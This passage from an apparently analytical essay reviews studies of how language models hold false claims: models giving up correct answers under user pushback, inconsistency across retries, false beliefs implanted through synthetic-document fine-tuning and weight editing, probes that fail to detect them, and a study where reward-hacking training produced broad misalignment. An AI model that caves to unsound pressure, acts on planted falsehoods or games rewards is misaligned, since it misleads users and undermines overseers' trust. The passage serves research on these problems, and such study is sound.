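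The true and false answers being compared should start with similar confidence, since models tend to be more confident in their true answers. The challenges should match in length and tone and differ only in the material they include, such as an entry on the right treaty or on another one. A search tool can also return either entry. The researcher should also ask some questions again without a challenge, since random sampling alone can change an answer.

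A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 25 errors in 500 questions, so false answers can be scarce. To get more, researchers can ask harder questions, insert a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, or train a false claim into the model and then debate the model about it. An inserted answer may be easier to correct than a real error, because the model might never have given that answer itself.

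### Right answers under pressure

Many experiments test only how models respond to unsound challenges to true answers. UNESCO and University College London tested 15 models this way for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged the models' correct answers first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and the researchers got some to deny that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

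*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users pushed back. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right. If accuracy started at about 90%, the models abandoned a little over a third of their correct answers. The loss was therefore probably partial, although *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) says that every model "gave up on providing correct answers" after repeated prompting.

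About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that models can reverse their answers "in eight out of 10 of these cases" when a user pushes back. A listener could easily take this to mean 80% of all challenged answers. With a starting accuracy of 90%, a model would lose closer to 30% of its right answers at the first disagreement.

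This pattern also doesn't show that fabricated evidence is less persuasive than bare disagreement, because the answers that were easiest to change had already changed by the time the researchers presented the evidence. A fair comparison would use a new conversation for each kind of challenge.

It is debatable whether fabricated evidence is always an unsound reason to doubt a claim. A model that cannot look up a plausible study may fairly treat it as a reason to doubt an obscure claim. But so much research supports the role of carbon dioxide that one unfamiliar study should hardly matter. Gemini 3 made the opposite mistake when it dismissed real news as forged. In both cases, the model misjudges how much weight to give a document the user supplies. Training a model to be more suspicious of such documents might therefore protect its true answers while making its false ones harder to correct.

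Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation in a conversation with repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, which their training data probably covered less.

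Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their errors when they had a second chance. A model that always reversed its answers to true-or-false questions would also correct 100% of its errors, so interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the same models change a right answer to a wrong one when they get the same second chance.

DeepSeek-R1 was also the most persuadable model in a test with increasingly argumentative prompts, mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not interpret the sarcasm reliably. Its score therefore partly reflects how hard it was to decide what the model had asserted.

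Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers called "reverberation". When a model does this, its measured resistance depends on which turn the conversation ends. Recording the model's position at every turn avoids the problem.

### Arguing against 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put sustained pressure on claims that ought to be among the easiest to defend. By a core belief they mean one on which many other beliefs depend, so that giving it up would force wide revisions. They chose five claims:

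- The Earth is round.
- The Apollo Moon landings happened.
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is true.
- Two plus two equals four.

Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the model rejected it. The researchers then spent up to 20 turns pressing the model to accept it. They questioned whether a language model can know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued. They gave no evidence about the claim, so every challenge was unsound in the sense used above.

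The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five new conversations for each model and claim. They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it disclaimed certainty while still affirming the truth.

All 16 models capitulated at some point. The eight October models typically took three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough to move all of them. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and explained what was wrong with them, but gave way later, after more sceptical arguments or criticism of their debating style. Usually, a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then accepted that this cast doubt on the particular claim, and finally withdrew the claim.

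A sensible response would have been to keep the claim while admitting that the argument was hard to answer, but no model that capitulated did this. If learning from data makes all of a model's knowledge doubtful, then "2 + 2 = 5" is at least as doubtful as "2 + 2 = 4". The argument might therefore justify less certainty about everything, but not a switch from four to five. This makes suspending judgement a milder failure than endorsing the falsehood. Sokol and colleagues count both as capitulation and do not report how often each occurred.

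They also count a model as having capitulated at a given turn if it did so in any of the five runs. If a model has a probability *q* of giving way in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one capitulation is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵.

This probability is 41% when *q* is 0.1 and 67% when *q* is 0.2, so a model that holds firm nine times out of ten would often appear to have failed. The runs were probably not fully independent, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated conversations more alike. Even so, the rule can only show that a model sometimes gives in. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge this and present their result as showing that a path to capitulation exists, not how often models capitulate.

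The number of turns is also hard to compare across models because the researchers adapted their challenges to the replies and used further techniques on models that had not yet capitulated. The paper is also inconsistent about when the conversations ended. According to a chart caption, every dialogue continued for all 20 turns, but according to the methods section, dialogues stopped at the first capitulation. The difference matters because a model might accept a flat Earth on one turn and reject it on the next.

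The larger gap in the study is the lack of matched peripheral claims, which are just as well known as core claims but have fewer consequences, such as that British postboxes are red. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether models give core claims special protection. Core claims might be much harder to dislodge than peripheral ones, even though 20 turns of pressure can sometimes do it. Sokol and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and Thorne in which models sometimes protected central claims but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

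The researchers also did not test people in the same conversations. They predict that people would more often keep the claim while conceding the argument. That seems likely for arithmetic, although a tired participant might agree to anything to end the conversation.

In some cases where a model gave in, it may have been pretending. After an appeal to trust, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat and described a sun that moved above it like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room, which reads a lot like a story. The prompts discouraged pretending, and the researchers excluded answers that the model explicitly framed as hypothetical, but a model can play along without labelling its answer that way. Asking about the Earth's shape in a new conversation, as the MASK benchmark does with its neutral questions, would show whether the model could still give the right answer, but not whether it had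 been pretending.

### Overvaluing a first answer and overreacting to criticism

Models abandon basic arithmetic under pressure, but ChatGPT's voice mode would not change its count of the letters in "seventeen". Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two opposing tendencies that could help explain this difference (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*).

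Researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the second prompt showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, a language model can't remember its answer once it is removed from the context. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

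| Gemma 3 12B changed its answer | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average across all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The model was much less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, the model never changed it, and its confidence was higher than when the answer was hidden. This extra confidence was unjustified because the model had received no new information about the city.

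The other tendency was to give too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* chooses the other option. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence should become

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If *p* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.7, the result is 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should keep its answer whenever *p* is greater than *a*.

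When the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell on average by about 2.6 times as much as it should have under the formula. In the example, a fall that large would lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence moved by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. Kumaran and colleagues also found the confidence level at which Gemma became more likely to keep its answer than to change it.

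| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually changed answers it held with confidence below 0.77 when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss on these questions. Gemma nearly always switched below each threshold and quickly became resistant above it.

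These thresholds depend on the model's confidence, not on whether its answer is true. A model with 0.7 confidence in a true answer may drop it after a worthless objection, while a model with 0.98 confidence in a false answer may keep it against advice that is usually right. Making the first answer visible strengthens the resistance in both cases. The role of confidence also fits the reflection results of Xu and colleagues, in which models kept their confident errors more often than their other errors.

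The first tendency might grow stronger over a long argument like the one about "seventeen", but Kumaran and colleagues used only two turns and did not test this.

The researchers tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and in one condition they replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, which were always right. So it was processing the question again as well as looking at its first answer.

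Together with the varying accuracy of the advice, this comes close to the two-by-two design. But the wrong answer was not the model's own, and the task was so easy that the model could work out the right answer immediately. It cannot work out a city's latitude in the same way, so errors about facts of that kind may be harder to remove.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with answers they could see, and, like Gemma, GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. These models are old, and the advice was only a claim about another model's accuracy, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to current chatbots or to arguments about the facts.

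Training may affect the balance between the two tendencies. Sokol and colleagues attribute the tendency to agree with users partly to human raters, who probably preferred agreeable answers. They also note that Anthropic used synthetic training data to make Claude Opus 4.7 less sycophantic when users push back. Such training could go wrong if every example showed a model defending a true answer against a bad objection, because the model might learn to keep its answer regardless of the objection. It would still get full marks on tests that challenge only true answers with bad objections, as would a model that had learned to weigh objections properly.

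In a study summarised by Sokol and colleagues, Wilie and colleagues found that even large models performed near chance on a test of whether they revise conclusions when new evidence warrants it. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept answers they should have changed.

### The same question on another try

A model may concede an error to one user and repeat it to the next, so a full measurement also requires asking the question again in new conversations and in different words.

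*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this kind of consistency on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and each of 18 models tried every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, they succeeded with only 85.8% of families on average.

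This standard is strict. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, the chance that four tries chosen at random from the six are all correct is one in three. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failures that occur every time are the better candidates for persistent false assertions.

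The published scores also let us calculate how often a failure repeats. The last column below divides the chance that all four tries fail by the chance that at least one fails.

| Model | At least one of four tries fails | All four fail | Share of failures that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5% | 2.1% | 84% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4.2% | 1.6% | 38% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 4.4% | 2.1% | 48% |
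| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.4% | 16.4% | 35% |

GPT-6.2 Astra fails the fewest questions, but its failures are by far the most likely to repeat. Its repetition rate is based on only about a dozen questions, so it may not hold on a larger test. Still, the result shows that a model can make few errors and repeat them often, in which case asking it again is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

Changing the question helps more. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one of the four versions and got the other three right on every try. Failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others, but different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. A second model may therefore repeat an error that the first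 model would have avoided with a slightly different question.

These versions may change the names, the order of the clauses, the picture or the correct answer, so they are not simple paraphrases. Answering another version correctly shows that a model has the skill, but not that it would withdraw its earlier false claim. Testing whether it would requires a reworded question with the same answer as the original.

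The scores also don't distinguish repeating one wrong answer from giving several different ones. A model that counts five mugs on all six tries and a model whose wrong count varies both score zero. To classify the causes of failure, Kelly and colleagues had another language model read one failed response for each model and question, and assumed that the other failures had the same cause. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, even though the prompt had changed a key detail. These errors seem more likely to repeat word for word, because the familiar riddle has one well-known answer. Recording each answer, as well as whether it was right, would show whether they do.

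## Measuring how far a false claim shapes other answers

Suppose a model says the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1880, ten years too early. It gives that year in all fifty new conversations and keeps it when users object. But when someone asks how old the bridge was in 2015, the model correctly answers 125, and in a timeline of Scottish engineering it puts the opening in 1890. The error scores very high on confidence and resistance to correction, but it affects the answer to only one question.

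A second model makes the same mistake. It gives the bridge's age in 2015 as 135 years, and when a user mentions a plaque dated 1890, it responds that the plaque must commemorate a repair. The claim is entrenched in this model because it spreads to related answers and the model interprets new evidence to fit it. Entrenched errors can also be harder to notice, since a user who asks only for the bridge's age doesn't see the wrong year it is based on.

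### Implanting false claims on purpose

Errors that arise on their own are hard to study because nobody knows how the model would have answered without them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so they could compare each altered model with the original. They wanted to measure "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's ordinary training.

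| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

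The researchers compared three ways to implant a claim. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes weights in a single layer so that a subject such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to a new answer.

The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model turned this into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, totaling about 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the fine-tuned model would not bring up the claim everywhere.

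### Tasks, implications and rough estimates

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of generality, their term for how far a claim spreads. In the first, the model does a practical task, such as writing the code for a smart oven. In the second, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim that doesn't mention the claim itself, such as which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it roughly estimates a quantity that is linked to the claim through several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

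Prompted and SDF models used most of the implanted claims in all three tests, although egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. The SDF models had seen the claims only in English documents, but they gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The researchers trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of 40,000 varied documents. These models, which were similar to the first Forth Bridge model, did about as well as the others when asked directly about the claim but much worse on the tests of generality. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without learning to use it, and the variety of the training documents largely determines whether it learns both.

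Published answers about one of the subtle claims show a weakness in how the study measures spread. The claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model cited the supposed research on traders and estimated $66 million, including some income from research partnerships. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't use the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model's explanation relied on the claim, but its estimate was almost the same as the one reached without it. These are single answers, and repeated runs would vary, but a test of entrenchment should check whether the estimate changes as well as whether the claim appears.

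A model can also bring up the subject of a false claim where it is irrelevant. One model, trained with SDF but without the added web pages on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding the web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document greatly reduced these mentions but did not eliminate them. Unrelated questions are therefore a useful control, because a model that mentions Relyvrio everywhere has not necessarily inferred what the claim implies.

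### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

In one robustness test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that supported the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns. SDF claims held up fairly well in these tests, except in the egregious group, but models often abandoned prompted claims.

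Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment, with 59% against. Under the sceptical system prompt, the prompted model gave the true result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When asked to find the error in a passage containing this claim, the SDF model objected to a detail about whether a court had blocked the resulting abortion ban, but did not flag the false vote result.

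The published debate on Kansas was a weak challenge, though. Claude mostly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly, a poor argument since a bare majority can be enough. Claude also did not tell the SDF model the actual result, so the model could keep its answer without ignoring good evidence. The prompted model eventually called its own account "problematic", but it didn't give the true result either.

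Better evidence had much more effect. In a further experiment, the SDF model's support for the false claim fell substantially when a web search returned a detailed true account, so a document can weaken an SDF claim that is robust against argument. But the original model moved towards the falsehood about as much, for most kinds of claim, when the search returned a detailed false account. Search results had more influence than the same material from a user or in a system prompt, which is consistent with Gemini 3's behaviour when Andrej Karpathy turned on search.

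Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce the share of false answers, whichever method was used to produce it. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and asked it to examine its own knowledge critically. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked for deeper analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a working day, and forced it to use a set number of tokens. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

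The model switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and switches were equally rare in both directions. It usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on plausible ones. More reasoning may therefore tend to favour whichever answer the model found more plausible before the false claim was implanted.

To test whether the SDF models were only playing along, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true and then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the SDF model did. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does more than make a model play a role.

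### What the probes found

The researchers also trained a standard probe on the models' internal activations, using 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline is a company. They applied it to true and false answers about each implanted claim. A claim passed only if the probe classified both the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Prompted and SDF claims usually passed, except for the most egregious ones.

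Adversarial probes are a stricter test because they are trained on examples of implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. If such a probe fails to detect a falsehood, the model represents it much as it represents true statements, at least as far as a linear classifier can detect.

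The adversarial probes caught most of the false claims. They missed only the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. The result for events after the cutoff needs some caution, because the published list of false claims includes an attack on Minnesota legislators in June 2025 that really took place, so a probe that classifies that claim as true is correct.

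If an adversarial probe catches a false claim, that doesn't show that the model has the right answer internally either. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted claims so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic material. But they found that one of these probes relied partly on features connected with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal something sounded. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, so the probe may have picked up on that style.

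### Claims that pass one test and fail another

The table summarises the main patterns, leaving out direct editing, which did poorly throughout.

| | Affects related answers | Survives challenge | Looks true to standard probes | Gets past adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted claims | Usually | Often not | Usually | No |
| SDF, egregious | Less reliably | Less reliably | Less reliably | No |
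| SDF, subtle | Usually | Usually | Usually | No |
| SDF, recent events | Usually | Usually | Usually | Often |

One of the egregious claims was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under Newton's inverse-square law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, while under an inverse-cube law it would fall to an eighth. The SDF model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the claim even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false.

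The model had some help in the critique test, where it was told that the text came from a model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same kind of request led only to a quibble about Kansas. Newton's law appears in a great many texts, so the right formula probably remained easy to retrieve after fine-tuning, and the wording of the request determined which formula the model produced. The false claim was strongly entrenched in problem-solving and absent in criticism, so averaging the two tests would make it look moderately entrenched and hide this difference.

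Prompted claims affected related answers, and the standard probe classified them as true, but models often abandoned them when challenged. The probe's output depends on the context as well as the weights. When the researchers added the sceptical system prompt, its readings fell further for prompted claims than for SDF claims. A standard probe may therefore detect which answer the current context supports, which can change with the next message.

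The researchers assessed each claim's prior plausibility by the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, was a weaker predictor.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar split with another method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim in a special tag before its document. They then put new claims in the tag. An answer counted as a success only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100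 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

The new claims also affected the model's answers about implications and its rough estimates almost as much as SDF claims did, except for events after the cutoff. In one case the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated, much as the second Forth Bridge model did with the plaque. The researchers also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations into the words they favour, and found little sign of words such as "false" or "wrong". But the model gave up the new claims more readily than SDF claims when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted them.

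Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the claim without citing the prompt. This raised several scores, but they warn that it makes the scores harder to trust, because the reward was nearly the same as the measure. Scores on a test of entrenchment would be similarly hard to trust if developers trained a model on that test and then used it to show that the training had worked.

### Reasoning that favours its starting point

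The experiments above mostly measure how far a particular claim spreads. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether reasoning tends to push a model further in the direction it already leaned, which is another aspect of entrenchment. The method doesn't require an implanted claim or a right answer.

It uses a property of unbiased reasoning. Suppose you think a statement is 80% likely to be true, and you expect to think it 88% likely after an hour of reflection. Then you already have reason to say 88% now. New evidence may move you up or down, but you should not be able to predict the direction from your starting belief. If *b*₀ is the starting belief, *b*₁ the final one and Δ*b* = *b*₁ − *b*₀, then an unbiased reasoner satisfies

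E[Δ*b* | *b*₀ = *p*] = 0 for every *p*.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. To test it, He and colleagues collect many pairs of starting and final beliefs and fit a straight line to the changes. The Martingale Score is the slope of this line:

*M* = Cov(Δ*b*, *b*₀) / Var(*b*₀).

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero, and so is the slope.

Suppose half of a model's beliefs start at 0.8 and end at 0.88 on average, and the other half start at 0.2 and end at 0.12 on average. The average changes are +0.08 and −0.08, and the starting beliefs are 0.6 apart, so the slope is 0.16/0.6, or about 0.27. The model has become surer of whatever it leaned towards at the start. If the beliefs instead ended at 0.74 and 0.26 on average, the slope would be −0.2, which would mean that the model predictably became less sure of its initial leanings.

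He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Each model was tested with no system prompt, with one telling it to consider that it might be wrong, and with one telling it to argue only for its existing view. With chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. All three exceptions came from paper review with the last prompt, which was meant to increase entrenchment.

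The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. These slopes are small, but their effects can accumulate. Applied at each of ten steps, a slope of 0.037 would move starting beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.93 and 0.07. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely reduced the average slope across all the experiments, from 0.075 with no system prompt to 0.072.

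Debate between two copies of a model had mixed effects. In forecasting, none of the 18 slopes under debate differed significantly from zero. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but in paper review the slope under debate was higher than the slope under chain-of-thought in 13 of 18 comparisons. A debate turn and a reasoning step may differ in length, so the two slopes are not strictly comparable.

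Reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the slope is positive. Suppose a model starts every question at a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, and favors the correct side nine times out of ten. After reasoning, it moves from 0.6 to 0.9 or from 0.4 to 0.1. This change is predictable because the model started out underconfident. The slope is 3, which is very large, but the model's Brier score has improved from 0.18 to 0.09.

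In forecasting, combinations with slopes further from zero tended to produce less accurate forecasts, as measured by Brier scores. With chain-of-thought reasoning, forecasts were slightly better than saying 50% every time when the slope was near zero, and worse than that when it was about 0.04. The link remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt, subject and reasoning method. They call it causal, but a model that forecasts badly for some other reason might also reason one-sidedly. They did not establish the link for paper review, where they suggest acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as right answers.

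The score may also partly measure the beliefs of the judge, GPT-4o, rather than those of the model being tested. GPT-4o assigned a probability to each step of reasoning, and its estimates correlated well with those of two people who rated small samples (0.88 and 0.72). But the published instructions call for GPT-4o's own estimate as an outside observer, starting before it has read any of the steps. Some of the slope may therefore reflect how one-sided text shifts GPT-4o's estimates.

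The score describes a set of answers, so it can't identify a particular false claim as entrenched. A model could also score zero and still assign 99% probability to a falsehood. The experiments covered only the models' own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so they don't measure how a model would respond to a document that contradicts its claim. That response was the most striking part of Karpathy's exchange.

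### Errors that nobody implanted

The leanings that He and colleagues measured arose on their own, but the evidence on belief depth comes from implanted claims. Results may be similar for ordinary errors, partly because SDF resembles ordinary training in that the model learns from documents. Replacing the people and institutions in the synthetic documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference, so a model might learn a misconception from a forum about as easily as from a journal. Even a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and false weakened only the egregious claims.

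But an SDF claim has an unusual amount of support. Models typically began to give the false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that agreed with one another and supplied the same background. A wrong birth year for a minor composer may come from two or three web pages, or from confusion with someone else. A model has no background story from which to draw further conclusions about such an error, so I expect it to affect other answers less.

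Gemini's error about the current year probably had much broader support in its training data. Few documents say outright that the present is 2024, but a huge variety of documents written up to the training cutoff are consistent with it. ChatGPT's count of the letters in "seventeen" had no comparable support and did not change how it spelled the word. If training on varied documents makes a claim affect more of a model's answers, as it did in the SDF experiments, this could explain why the wrong year affected so many of Gemini's answers, but nobody has tested this explanation.

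*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that even the full set of tests measures depth. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly. The models then spoke favourably of it, but when further training taught them to do it, they became broadly misaligned, as models not trained on such documents also tend to do. Instructing the models during that further training that the hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. The documents had changed what the models said about reward hacking without breaking its existing association with bad behaviour.

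Jose and Stastny found that SDF worked more predictably when it added new associations than when it had to override old ones. An ordinary error about an obscure fact may have little to override, in which case it should resemble the plausible implanted claims more than the inverse-cube law.

Implanting a claim may also make it harder to study. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training on false claims made true and false statements harder for a linear probe to separate. Sutradhar and Roger similarly found that models given a single claim by SDF became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A probe might therefore miss an implanted falsehood partly because the training made true and false statements harder to distinguish in general. An ordinary error would not necessarily have this side effect.

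The split results may carry over better than the overall scores. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a claim varies with context probably depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. If so, a model that learned a false law of physics from ordinary training data might also use it in calculations but reject it in a critique.

*Layer of Truth* comes closer to ordinary training. It repeats false versions of well-known facts in the style of social media, news, forums, wikis and academic writing to find out how much exposure it takes to change a model's answer. A more direct approach would be to find errors that a model already makes in every new conversation and apply the tests of generality to them. Researchers would have no earlier version of the model to compare with, but they could use a similar model that answers the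 original question correctly as a control. For the Forth Bridge, they would ask both models for the bridge's age, a timeline and an explanation of the plaque, and count how often the answers fit 1880.

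## Whether raters agree on which cases count

Persistent false assertion is a cluster concept, which means it has no required features. If two raters disagree about whether a transcript shows one, neither can settle the matter by naming a condition that the case fails, as they could by counting the sides of a shape to check whether it is a triangle. If raters often disagree, the number of cases counted depends mainly on who the raters are.

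Raters can disagree even when they apply the same criterion. In the argument about "seventeen", one rater might record ChatGPT's "Alright" as a concession, while another might wait for the next turn, in which ChatGPT stood by its answer. DeepSeek-R1's sarcastic replies in the University of Arizona study raise the same problem.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 transcripts as cases, and five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so they agree on 90%. But if each had picked ten transcripts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, mostly because both would have left the same ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

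κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If a second pair of raters each mark 50 of the 100 transcripts and also agree on 90%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. In the second pair, 45 of the 50 transcripts each rater marked were also marked by the other, compared with half in the first pair.

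A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Other statistics suit other kinds of rating.

| Statistic | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters put every case into a category |
| Fleiss's kappa | Every case gets the same number of labels, possibly from different people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps allowed, using categories, ranks or numbers |
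| Intraclass correlation | Raters give numerical scores |

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 3, it can weight a disagreement between 0 and 3 more heavily than one between 2 and 3. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters.

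Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These labels don't account for how rare the cases are, and rarity can lower kappa sharply even when the raters are just as skilled. Suppose each of two raters recognises 90% of genuine cases and wrongly marks 5% of everything else, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the transcripts are genuine cases, the raters agree on 86% of transcripts and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are genuine, they agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.23, and only about a quarter of the transcripts each rater marks are genuine.

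Persistent false assertions are probably rare among a good model's answers, so a random sample will usually give a low kappa. Researchers can raise it by adding suspected cases, which also gives raters more cases they might disagree on. But the higher kappa then measures agreement on the mixed sample, not on ordinary conversations.

### Psychiatrists' ratings of delusions

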